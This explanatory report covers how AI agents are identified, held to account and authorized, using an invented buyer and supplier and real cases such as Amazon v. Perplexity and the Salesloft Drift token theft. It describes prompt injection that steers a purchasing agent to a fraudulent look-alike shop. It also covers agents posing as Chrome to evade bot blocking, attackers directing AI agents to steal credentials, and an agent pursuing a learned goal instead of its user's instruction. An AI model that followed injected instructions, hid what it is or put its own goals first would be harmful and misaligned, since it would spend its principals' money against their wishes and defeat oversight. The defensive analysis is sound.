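*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Twelve were chat assistants, five mainly operated a browser or a device, and 13 automated business tasks. The index is based on public documents and some demonstrations, not on tests of the agents' behavior.

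| Documented practice | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No stated policy of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| Publish a stable user-agent string and IP addresses for websites to check | 7 |
| Use a user-agent string like Chrome's and a home or local IP address | 6 |
| Sign their requests | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |

Some of the 21 agents may disclose what they are even though their makers don't document it. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents. The six agents that resemble Chrome are better evidence of concealment, though browsers also copy Chrome for innocent reasons. The company Browser Use advertises that its agent gets past bot-blocking systems and browses "like a human".

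Makers of business agents generally leave disclosure to their customers. If Alder bought its purchasing agent from one of them, Alder would have to decide what the agent tells Birch. The index excludes agents that companies build for internal use, so it would not count one Alder built itself.

More companies have started signing since then. CHEQ, which sells bot detection, lists Google, Shopify and OpenAI as signers and says Amazon's cloud service now lets customers' browser agents sign. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* named ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as the first outside agents Cloudflare would classify as signed.

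These lists don't show how much agent traffic is signed. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says the company signs only some requests from some of its agents. It advises websites to keep checking IP addresses and user-agent strings as well.

A signature from a shared service also identifies only the provider, not the user directing the agent. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists OpenAI as the operator but marks the access as "intermediary", which means end users can control the agent.

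Agents also use credentials to reach tools and data, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which 20 of the 30 agents in the index support. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) analyzed more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers, which offer tools to agents. Of these, 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on long-lived secrets such as API keys, and 8.5% used OAuth.

Skverer works for Astrix, which sells protection for such credentials. The study also gives every published program equal weight, whether it is an abandoned experiment or a server that thousands of companies use. Even so, it suggests that many agents reach outside services with a secret that identifies at most an account.

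### What a missing signature means

Signing is optional under Web Bot Auth, so an unsigned order at Birch's web shop could come from Mara herself, an honest agent that doesn't sign its requests, or a fraudster. A proxy might also have removed the signature on the way.

Birch learns little from a missing signature. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 orders, people send 900 and agents send 100, and agents sign 20 of theirs. That leaves 980 unsigned orders, 80 of them from agents. A missing signature therefore lowers Birch's estimated chance that the sender is an agent only from 10% to about 8%, and it gives Birch no information about whether the sender is honest.

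A missing signature does count against a sender who claims to be an agent that always signs. According to Staufer and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent signs every web request, so Birch should suspect an unsigned request in that agent's name. But an unsigned request in the name of Google's agent may well be genuine. An impostor can avoid suspicion over a missing signature by claiming to be an ordinary copy of Chrome.

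Birch could refuse every unsigned order, but that would turn away the 900 people. If it refused signed orders instead, those 20 agents would have a reason to stop signing.

### Amazon and Perplexity

This incentive is central to a lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an AI assistant that can shop for users through their own Amazon logins. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to adopt a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

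Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of presenting the Comet browser's activity as that of a person using Google Chrome (complaint quoted in Educated Guesswork, *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*). Amazon says its Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves, and claims a "right to know and control who is accessing its private servers". Perplexity replied that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users of the Comet browser" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

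Amazon won the first ruling in March 2026, when Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to keep Comet's agent out of customers' accounts. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes the judge's finding that Comet enters an account "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Perplexity appealed, and court stays kept the order from taking effect, according to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026).

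On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the injunction. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that "access" means entering a computer system and that the Act applies to the person who enters it. The court found that the user had entered Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity.

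McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. It limited its decision to this Act, a similar California law and the facts before it, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. It noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

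Amazon asked the full court to rehear the appeal. On 10 September the court left the August ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. The case is back before the district court. The rulings so far concern who accessed Amazon's computers and do not decide whether Comet must identify itself.

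Amazon also blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see passwords. Amazon evidently recognized at least some of Muse's visits without a signature, so a site can block some unsigned agents. But it has to guess which visitors are agents, and it may block real customers by mistake.

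### Why websites want to know

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which tell a restaurant that they are ordering for someone else. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that such services should "operate openly" and accept a business's decision not to take part.

In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer complains more broadly that websites can no longer distinguish between human visitors, legitimate agents and bots that copy content. Birch would need to tell them apart to set different limits for each.

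Security is another reason for agents to identify themselves. In 2025, researchers found several ways to make Comet follow instructions hidden in web pages, an attack called prompt injection. Amazon argues that this puts its customers' accounts at risk. Educated Guesswork, a blog by the former Mozilla engineer Eric Rescorla, replies that the danger is real but no worse than a serious flaw in an ordinary browser. This argument weakens the case for banning Comet more than the case for labeling it. If Amazon knew which orders came from Comet, it could ask customers to confirm large ones and find the affected orders after someone discovered a new attack.

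Amazon also has a commercial motive, because it sells prominent places in its search results and an agent can skip those advertisements. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* notes that Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and that critics fear Amazon will use its rules to keep out competitors.

Websites may block agents that identify themselves. Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had added a rule against "ChatGPT-User", the name ChatGPT uses when it fetches live information. Whether agents should have to identify themselves therefore depends on whether a website may refuse software its own customer has chosen. If a website has that right, an agent that poses as Chrome defeats it. Otherwise, requiring the agent's name mostly helps the site enforce a refusal it had no right to make.

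### When the agent counts as the user

Perplexity argues that an agent has the same permissions as its user. Staufer and colleagues quote its claim that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch pages for someone. On this view, Comet is a tool Mara uses, like her keyboard, and Amazon has no more reason to ask about one than the other.

Rescorla supports the general idea. Browser makers have long held that a browser should serve its user even when a website's operator would prefer otherwise, for example by blocking advertisements. Copying Chrome's user-agent string is also common, because many websites disable features for browsers they don't recognize. Chrome's own string contains "Mozilla" and "Safari" for much the same reason.

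However, an agent no longer has to conceal itself for pages to display properly. It can send Chrome's user-agent string for compatibility and identify itself in a separate signature. Perplexity's stronger reason for not identifying its agent is that sites may block it.

The comparison with a human assistant also weakens Perplexity's argument when something goes wrong. If an assistant logs in with Mara's password, the log shows only Mara's name, as it would with an impersonation token, so she would have trouble denying that she ordered 50,000 bolts.

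In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman raises the possibility that Amazon might pursue users instead if Perplexity is "off the hook". He also expects courts to look closely at what each agent's maker does to help, because at some undefined point the law could treat the maker as the one acting. A record that separates the user's instructions from the maker's would help settle that question, unlike a log that shows only a customer using Chrome.

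### Tracking and gatekeepers

Several civil liberties and open-web groups supported Perplexity in the appeal. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group (EFF) filed with Mozilla, the AI research group EleutherAI and others, asked the court to reverse the injunction. After the ruling, EFF wrote that big companies too often use the computer fraud law to "bully upstarts". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* describes a separate brief, filed with the American Civil Liberties Union, against Amazon's broad reading of the law. These objections concern the computer fraud law, and a website could ask agents to identify themselves without relying on it.

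Labeling a request only as "automated" reveals little about Mara, and if she has logged in to a store, the company already knows who she is. The privacy risk grows when a key belongs to one person's agent. If Mara's agent signed every request with its own key, a bolt supplier, a pharmacy and a newspaper could compare logs and see that the same visitor had used all three. They could build a profile without knowing her name, and a single purchase could then reveal who she is.

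A key that names a role reduces this risk. Alder could sign as `purchasing` and keep a private record of which employee gave each instruction. Birch would know whom to ask about a bad order without seeing Mara's name. The role hides Mara if Alder has 40 buyers, but it identifies her if she is the only one. Birch also has to rely on Alder to keep the record and produce it.

Anonymous credentials hide which agent is visiting a website. In one common design, an issuer checks the agent once and signs a batch of single-use tokens without seeing their final contents. The agent gives a website one token per visit. The website can check the issuer's signature, but it can't work out which agent received the token, even if it and the issuer share their records. The issuer can still limit traffic by giving the agent, for example, only 100 tokens a day.

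This suits an agent that reads price lists, because the supplier mostly wants to avoid thousands of requests a minute, but not one that orders on credit. Web Bot Auth doesn't provide anonymous authentication, so a site that wanted to support both anonymous and identified agents would need a second system. Meunier and Major also leave out any way for websites to share their assessments of an agent. This limits the spread of blacklists, but it also means that an agent can't carry a good record at Birch over to the next shop.

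Anonymous tokens don't remove gatekeepers, because someone has to decide which agents get them. Signed requests have a similar problem in practice. Any website can fetch a public key and check a signature itself, but many will leave this to the company that already filters their traffic. Google's instructions refer site owners to such providers, and Cloudflare decides which agents appear in its "signed agent" category. A small developer could sign every request correctly and still have its agent blocked by thousands of sites because one company hasn't listed it.

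The protocol's openness only partly addresses that fear. It lets Birch overrule its provider, but Birch has to know that the provider is blocking a buyer Birch would have welcomed. Providers could make this easier by publishing their criteria and giving developers a way to appeal.

### Duties to identify

Meunier and Major list regulatory compliance among the reasons for agents to identify themselves, without naming a regulation. Existing disclosure laws mostly protect people from being deceived by a machine. California prohibits using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

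These laws could apply if Alder's agent negotiated by chat with a salesperson at Birch, but they don't clearly apply when the agent fills in an order form that only software reads. Even in the chat, the disclosure "I am an AI system" wouldn't identify the agent's operator.

In Amazon's case, the duty for agents to identify themselves comes from its Conditions of Use. This contract binds the customers who accept it, but whether it also binds the company that made their software is a separate question. Birch could write a similar rule for its own shop and apply it only to orders on credit.

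## What can still be attributed after credentials are stolen?

Suppose an order for 50,000 bolts reaches Birch's ordering API with a valid bearer token for Alder's account, and Alder says its agent never sent it. Birch's log shows that the token passed every check, but the log would look the same if a thief had sent the order with a copy of the token.

### What a valid token is worth as evidence

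A likelihood ratio measures how well a piece of evidence separates two explanations. Here it is the chance of seeing the evidence if a thief sent the order, divided by the chance of seeing it if Alder's agent did. An investigator multiplies the earlier odds of theft by this ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | thief) / P(evidence | Alder's agent)

Suppose Birch knows from experience that thieves send one in ten of the orders that customers dispute, so the odds of theft are 1 to 9. A valid token is certain to appear in the log whether a thief or the agent sent the order, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9. A stronger signature on the token wouldn't help, because it prevents forgery but doesn't stop a thief from copying a valid token.

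The entry rules out people who never had the token, and Birch can use it to identify which customer to call. But it can't establish whether Alder or a thief placed the order. If Alder placed it and now regrets it, Alder can blame a thief, and Birch can't use its log to refute the claim.

Birch needs evidence that a thief and the agent would produce at different rates. With invented figures, it might look like this:

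| Evidence | Chance if a thief sent the order | Chance if Alder's agent did | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid bearer token | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Network address that Alder has never used | 80% | 2% | 40 |
| Sent between midnight and 5 a.m. | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| No matching order in Alder's log | 95% | 1% | 95 |

The unfamiliar address alone raises the odds of theft from 1:9 to 40:9, or about 82%. Adding the time of night raises them to 240:9, or about 96%. Birch can multiply the ratios only if the clues are independent. If Alder had moved the agent to a new host that evening, the move could explain both the address and the hour, and Birch would have counted one innocent event twice as evidence of theft.

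The gap in Alder's log has the highest ratio, but Alder keeps that log and would save money if the order were missing from it. The 1% figure assumes that Alder hasn't deleted anything. A record from the cloud host would be more convincing, because the host has no stake in the bolt order.

A thief can also weaken a clue by imitating the owner. With the figures above, an order from one of Alder's usual addresses has a ratio of about 0.2 (20% divided by 98%), which lowers the chance of theft to about 2%. If thieves worked through Alder's own cloud account 90% of the time, the ratio would be about 0.92, and the address would barely change Birch's estimate.

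Host attestation is harder to fake remotely. If Birch required fresh, signed evidence about the machine behind each order, a thief using another machine couldn't provide it, but a thief who had taken over Alder's machine might.

### What a thief has to hold

The type of credential determines how much a thief needs, and how much the log can reveal afterwards:

| Credential | What the thief must hold | How long it works | What the log shows |
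|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | A copy of the key | Until someone replaces it, possibly years later | The customer account |
| Refresh token | A copy, and often the client's own credential as well | Until it expires or the issuer cancels it, often weeks or months | The usual client renewing its access |
| Short-lived bearer token | A copy | Until it expires, often within an hour | The usual client, and perhaps the user |
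| Key-bound token (DPoP or mutual TLS) | A copy, and use of the matching private key | Until the token expires; the key may allow new ones | The usual client and its usual key |
| Hardware-held key | Control of a program that may sign with it, or that program's permission | While the thief keeps that access | The usual key; the hardware service may log each signature |

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) is an OAuth mechanism that works on individual requests. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the agent's public key in the access token, and the agent signs a small proof with each request. This proof is much like WIMSE's but also covers the request's HTTP method. In the mutual TLS version, the token instead contains a fingerprint of the agent's certificate, and Birch accepts the token only over a connection that uses that certificate.

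Refresh tokens can reveal a theft if the authorization server replaces them at every use. Suppose a thief and Alder's agent both hold the same refresh token. Whoever uses it first gets a new one, and the other then presents a token that the server has already cancelled. This reuse indicates that two parties probably hold copies, but not which of them is the thief. The safe response is to cancel the new token too and make Alder authorize the agent again.

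A hardware-held key can't leave the device or vault that stores it. Wilcox (2026) describes how Microsoft uses this method for many of its GitHub apps. Each app sends signing requests to a cloud vault and needs only permission to use the key. A thief who copies the app's files therefore doesn't get the key, but one who obtains the app's permission could also request signatures from the vault.

### When the thief controls the machine

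Key binding makes a valid request better evidence that the owner sent it. Suppose that in nine out of ten thefts the thief has only a copy of the token, and in the tenth the thief also controls Alder's machine. All ten thieves could place an order with a bearer token, but only the one who controls the machine could do so with a key-bound token. A valid key-bound request therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 for having come from a thief rather than the owner. If the odds that a thief sent it were 1 to 9, they become 1 to 90, and the probability falls from 10% to about 1%.

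Machine takeovers make up all of that remaining 1%. In a takeover, Alder's own software signs whatever the thief gives it. Moving the key into hardware doesn't prevent this, because the hardware signs for any program with the right permission. The other clues don't help either, because the order comes from Alder's usual address and the host may still pass attestation. Birch can still attribute the order to Alder's machine, but it can't tell who was directing the machine.

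Key binding does limit how long the thief can continue. Once Alder removes the thief from the machine, the thief can't sign anything new. If Birch requires each proof to contain a value Birch has just chosen, proofs the thief made earlier are useless too.

The worst key to lose is the one that Alder's issuer uses to sign credentials. With this key, a thief can create credentials for the purchasing agent, for Mara or for an employee who doesn't exist, and Birch's log will record whichever name the thief chose. Proof of possession doesn't help, because the thief can name their own key in the forged credential and prove possession of that. Short lifetimes don't help much either, because the thief chooses the expiry time and can always issue another.

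A forged credential may still be identifiable if the issuer gives every credential a unique ID and logs it, because the forged credential's ID will not be in the log. But Birch can't see that log, and an intruder who reached the signing key may also have altered the log. Alder has to replace the signing key, which also invalidates every legitimate credential signed with it. Every action that companies have logged under Alder's names since the theft is in doubt until someone checks it against other records.

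### How long a removed key keeps working

After Alder discovers a theft, it has to make other companies stop accepting the credential. Web Bot Auth has no revocation mechanism, so Alder can only delete the stolen key from its directory and wait for websites' stored copies to expire.

In an example from Meunier and Major, a website may store the directory for 24 hours. Suppose Birch fetches Alder's directory at 09:00 on Monday, and Alder removes a stolen key at 09:10. Birch may go on accepting that key until 09:00 on Tuesday. If Alder's agent visits 100 suppliers whose copies expire at times spread evenly through the day, 75 will still accept the key six hours after its removal, and 50 after twelve hours.

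Alder can shorten this delay to at most an hour by letting websites store the directory for only that long, but each busy website then has to fetch it 24 times a day instead of once. If suppliers get keys from a company that redistributes them, the delay also depends on how often that company publishes updates.

Alder has to publish a working directory that omits the stolen key. Taking the whole directory offline would be a mistake, since Meunier and Major forbid websites to discard a stored key merely because a fetch failed. Without that rule, a brief outage would cancel an operator's keys everywhere at once.

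They call the lifetime of signatures the only lever that acts faster. This is true of a copied signature, which stops working when it expires, perhaps after a minute. But short lifetimes don't stop a thief who has the private key, because the thief can keep making new signatures until websites drop the key.

### Warning Birch directly

Organizations can respond faster if they warn each other about security events. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, which the draft by Kasselman and colleagues uses for these warnings, lets one organization send another a signed message when, for example, a login session ends or a credential changes.

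Birch would first need to subscribe to Alder's warnings. When Alder discovers the theft at 09:10, its system sends Birch a message that identifies the affected agent or account. Birch checks the message's signature, finds the account in its own records and ends the agent's access, possibly within seconds. Birch decides how to respond, so it could also hold recent orders for review.

The date of a warning can also help with attribution. If Alder reports a stolen key on Monday and the order for 50,000 bolts arrives on Tuesday, Alder's claim of theft is much more credible than if it first reported the theft when the bill came. The warning is weaker evidence about orders placed earlier on Monday, since Alder may not know when the theft happened.

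The two companies have to set up the connection beforehand, which is practical for regular trading partners but not for an agent comparing prices across a hundred websites. Alder should also protect the key it uses for warnings separately from its issuing key. Otherwise, an intruder who steals the issuing key could also send false warnings and cut off legitimate agents.

The software at each end also has to support the system. In *Microsoft Entra ID under the hood*, Wiggers (2026) examined a related feature of Microsoft's login service called continuous access evaluation. Wiggers set out to measure details that a popular diagram of the feature omits, such as how long a token keeps working after someone revokes a user's access, and whether the feature has any effect if the client program never requested it.

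These delays begin only when somebody notices the theft. In the first of three recent cases, noticing it took much longer than the withdrawal.

### Salesloft Drift

Drift is Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams. It held OAuth tokens that let it reach its customers' data in other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an intruder used stolen tokens to export large amounts of that data from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.

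CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* reports Google's count of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, although Salesforce referred to "a small number of customers". According to a Google analyst, one token stolen from Salesloft gave the intruder access to the tokens of every organization connected to Drift. The attacks stopped when the companies revoked the tokens.

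The intruder's activity appeared under Drift's name in customers' systems. Larsen and colleagues told customers to look for unusual activity by the "Drift connection user" and to review logins by the Drift app, but Drift's normal work appeared in both places too. They also published 20 network addresses and four user-agent strings associated with the intruder.

These clues vary in strength. Eighteen of the addresses were exits from Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Drift's own servers had little reason to use Tor, so a login from one of those addresses has a very high likelihood ratio. Two of the user-agent strings are weaker evidence because they are the standard ones for common Python libraries, and many legitimate programs also send them.

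The clues distinguished the intruder from Drift but did not reveal who the intruder was. Google labeled the group UNC6395 and had not determined its origin or motives when CyberScoop published its article. The intruder deleted some of the jobs it ran, but their logs survived.

Establishing the extent of the theft also took time. Salesloft first said that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected. On 28 August, investigators confirmed that the intruder had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read email in a very small number of Google accounts. Salesforce's logs could not have recorded this access, because those tokens were for Google accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift, or connected to it, as potentially compromised.

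If customers' systems had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own IP addresses, they would have blocked the logins through Tor. Stronger separation inside Salesloft could have prevented one stolen token from giving access to all the others, and would probably have reduced the scale of the breach more than any other measure.

Key-bound tokens would also have helped, as long as Drift didn't keep the keys beside the tokens. If Drift had kept its keys in hardware, the intruder would have had to work through Drift's own systems, making the theft slower and easier to stop. But customers would have seen Drift's usual addresses in their logs, and the best evidence would have been in Salesloft's records.

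The intruder had been using the tokens for 12 days when the companies revoked them. Earlier detection could have cut most of that time. Faster revocation would have made little difference, since an extra day's delay would have lengthened the theft by about 8%.

### Thousands of credentials in six hours

Detection has to be much faster when attackers use AI agents. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (8 September 2026) describes a case from the second quarter of the year. An attacker who had broken into one organization's cloud systems used a group of AI agents there to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that the credentials belonged to third parties.

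Investigators from Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, traced the campaign to an actor they suspect was motivated by money. The attacker's AI agents solved technical problems and changed network addresses without human help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). But Google said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack in the wild. In this case, the attacker broke in first and then instructed the agents.

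The traffic left from the compromised organization's own addresses, so it looked legitimate. A third party that looked up one of these addresses from its log would have found the name of another victim. According to EconoTimes' *Google Details AI-Driven Theft of Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), Google did not identify that organization or the attacker, give an exact count, or explain what happened to the credentials afterwards.

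A filter that blocks addresses with a bad reputation would probably have let this traffic through. Checking whether each credential had been used from the organization's address before might have caught later misuse, because most of the credentials' owners would never have connected from there.

Google did not specify what types of credentials the attacker took, so the value of other controls is less certain. If they were tokens, short lifetimes would have reduced the number that were still usable. For example, if the attacker stole tokens at a steady rate over six hours and each worked for an hour after it was stolen, only about a sixth would still have worked at the end of the six hours. Static keys would all have worked until their owners replaced them. Binding each token to a key would have made a copied token useless without that key.

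Web Bot Auth's 24-hour directory cache would have outlasted the six-hour operation. A shared signal could have reached other companies in time, but only if someone had noticed the activity while it was happening.

### Exposed application secrets

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes the third case, in which developers had left OAuth application secrets in public code on GitHub. These secrets are passwords that programs use to prove their identity to an authorization server. The attackers' agents then acted as the applications that owned the secrets.

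*Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that, from 28 October, researchers saw sign-ins from a single network address to several tenants, which are organizations' separate areas in a cloud service. The sign-ins used application credentials that were still valid, so the identity in each victim's records was the application's. In one case, the intruders took data and more credentials and used the victim's Azure AI services.

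The shared address was the best clue, but a single tenant might see only a familiar application signing in from a new place, which can happen for innocent reasons. A company that can compare many tenants may see the same address using the credentials of unrelated applications, which is much harder to explain innocently. The security company Todyl had described a campaign from the same address a day before Microsoft's report.

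In an earlier case, on 15 October, someone used one such credential, from a backup application made by the software company ConnectWise, to sign in to the tenants of ConnectWise's customers. Fernando (2026), in *Entra Multi-Tenant App Mistakes Every SaaS Builder and Admin Should Know*, reports that the security company Huntress confirmed 173 affected tenants. Fernando adds that most software vendors use one application and one credential for all their customers. Robinson (2026), in *Principal Problems*, likewise attributes the breach's reach, more than 100 tenants, to a single stolen credential.

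Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the ConnectWise intrusion to a group it calls Storm-0940, which used the AI tool ARTEX. The attackers in the November report also used ARTEX, but that doesn't show they were the same group. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used it. If all six are equally likely suspects and equally likely to use ARTEX, finding traces of the tool leaves each group's chance at one in six. Investigators of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face also had to look beyond the agent's activity to find its operator.

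Ordinary login security would not have prevented the misuse of these secrets. According to Fernando (2026), *Conditional Access Gaps and the App Back Door, with Brandon Colley*, measures such as passkeys add protection when people sign in but don't cover an old application that has its own secret.

The most direct control is to have no secret that a developer could publish. Microsoft's *Identity Management* recommends managed identities, where the cloud platform confirms the identity of a program running on it, and workload identity federation, where a service accepts an identity issued elsewhere. Both work much like the attested identities that SPIFFE provides, but the receiving service has to support them. Wilcox's team signs with a vault because GitHub doesn't yet accept this kind of identity from its apps.

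A vault gives a stored password to any program with permission to read it. If a company instead stores a signing key that can't leave the vault, programs receive only signatures. Jones reports that the intruders in one tenant stole credentials from its vaults. Signing keys that couldn't leave the vaults would have been much harder to steal.

According to Nair (2026), in *Microsoft Entra ID To Block New App Passwords*, administrators can now also block new application secrets and remove existing ones. Removing them all at once will also disconnect any legitimate program that still depends on one, so companies will probably take longer to remove existing secrets than to block new ones.

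## How can anyone tell whether the agent did what it was asked to do?

An agent can place a bad order even if nobody has stolen its credentials. Suppose Mara tells Alder's purchasing agent to buy bolts for no more than €5,000, and expects it to buy from Birch. The agent spends €4,900 at `birch-bolts.example`, a shop that a fraudster built to look like Birch's. The agent's certificate is genuine, its token correctly identifies Mara, and the amount is within her limit. Every identity and permission check succeeds, even though nobody at Alder wanted to buy from this shop.

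In their NIST concept paper, Booth and colleagues treat this gap as unsolved. They ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions and how to link those actions to a person's authorization.

### Three causes of a wrong order

The order could have gone wrong in three ways:

- **Prompt injection.** Someone outside Alder hid an instruction in a page that the agent read, and the agent followed it.
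- **Misreading.** Mara asked for bolts "from the usual place", and the agent took the top search result for Birch to be the usual place.
- **An unwanted goal.** The agent understood Mara but pursued something else. For example, it may have learned to finish tasks quickly, and the look-alike shop asked fewer questions at checkout.

The order looks the same in the shop's log whichever of these happened. Alder needs to know the cause because clearer instructions would fix a misreading but do little against a fraudster.

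| Cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text in something the agent read that steers it to the look-alike |
| Misreading | No such text, and an instruction with more than one reasonable meaning |
| Unwanted goal | No such text, a clear instruction, and similar choices in other tasks |

Causes can also combine. If Mara doesn't name a supplier, a hostile page has more room to suggest one.

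Alder could test for prompt injection by rerunning the task in a closed environment. If the agent picked the look-alike in 30 of 50 runs with the original page, and in none of 50 runs after Alder removed the suspicious text, that would be strong evidence that the text caused the order. Alder would need a saved copy of the page and the same version of the model, which the provider may have replaced by then.

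### The confused deputy

Programs misused other people's authority long before AI agents existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a fault at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics. Users could also tell the compiler where to put debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

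Hardy argues that the code for writing the output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. From then on, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and no way to specify which it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but some programs needed more than two.

Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it, so they could not give one to the compiler.

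Alder's agent is in a similar position. It has authority to spend Alder's money, and it reads text written by strangers who don't. If a stranger's page gets the agent to order from the look-alike, that stranger has used the agent's authority to spend Alder's money.

An agent is harder to fix than the compiler. Tymshare's programmers knew which line of code wrote the statistics and which wrote the user's output, so they could attach the right permission to each. A language model receives Mara's request, the agent's standing instructions and the shop's page together as text, and may follow instructions in any of them. Alder therefore has to apply Hardy's solution outside the model, for example with a payment credential that works only for Birch. With that credential, the agent couldn't pay the look-alike, whatever the model selected.

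This works only if someone other than the model chooses the supplier. If Mara wants the agent to find the best offer on the open web, its choice has to depend on text that suppliers wrote. Booth and colleagues propose tracking where an agent's prompts and other inputs came from, so that a system can use this information when deciding whether to allow an action. Alder could then let a web page influence which bolts the agent buys but not whom it pays.

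### How often would an attack have to work?

Google announced AP2, a protocol for purchases by agents, in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, and treats every agent and language model as a potential attacker.

The documentation gives no success rate for these attacks, but even a low rate would matter. If each hostile page had an independent 1% chance of misleading the agent, an agent that read 100 such pages would have a 63% chance of following at least one:

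1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A defense that cut the rate to 0.1% would lower this to about 10%. That is a large improvement, but 10% is still too risky for an agent with an unlimited budget. An attacker may also do better than these figures by privately testing many versions of an attack on a similar agent and publishing only one that works.

### Keeping credentials from the model

In the IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues, the language model has no access to credentials, so the agent's ordinary code has to hold them. When the model returns text that selects a purchase, this code attaches the token, signs the request and sends it.

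According to the draft, the rule should stop the model from using or exposing credentials. But the model helps select which services the agent calls. If it selects the look-alike, the agent's code signs the order with Alder's key. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the key, just as the Tymshare user didn't need to hold the permission that the compiler had.

The rule is still worth following, because an attacker who can only mislead the agent can do only what the agent can do, and only while the agent is reading the attacker's text. The orders also appear in Alder's own log, if it keeps one. An attacker with a stolen bearer token could work from another machine until the token expired.

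To prevent misuse, a part of the system that doesn't take instructions from the model has to check each action. Liu and colleagues assume that the agent's ordinary code is trustworthy and the model is not, so everything the model proposes must stay within limits that the user approved. AP2 suggests putting the agent's key behind a tool whose fixed code checks each purchase before signing it. That code needs a reliable statement of what Mara allowed.

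### Who signs a mandate, and when

A mandate is a signed statement of what an agent may do and within what limits. AP2 uses two for each purchase. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the supplier, and the payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either can be "open", setting limits for a future purchase, or "closed", covering one final order.

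If Mara is present, she approves the final order. The supplier signs a list of the goods and prices, and Mara sees it on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, such as a wallet app. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires that no language model control this screen. Mara confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and signs both closed mandates with her key.

If she wants the agent to buy while she is away, the process has more steps:

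1. The agent drafts the open mandates, and the trusted surface shows her the limits.
2. Mara confirms, and her key signs them. They include the agent's public key, so copies alone are useless to a thief.
3. The agent later chooses the goods, and the supplier signs the checkout.
4. The agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. Each contains a hash of the supplier's checkout, which ties the payment to those goods.
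5. The credential provider, such as Mara's digital wallet, compares the payment mandate with her limits and releases a payment token.
6. The supplier compares the checkout mandate with her limits, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this order.
7. The supplier and the processor each sign a receipt.

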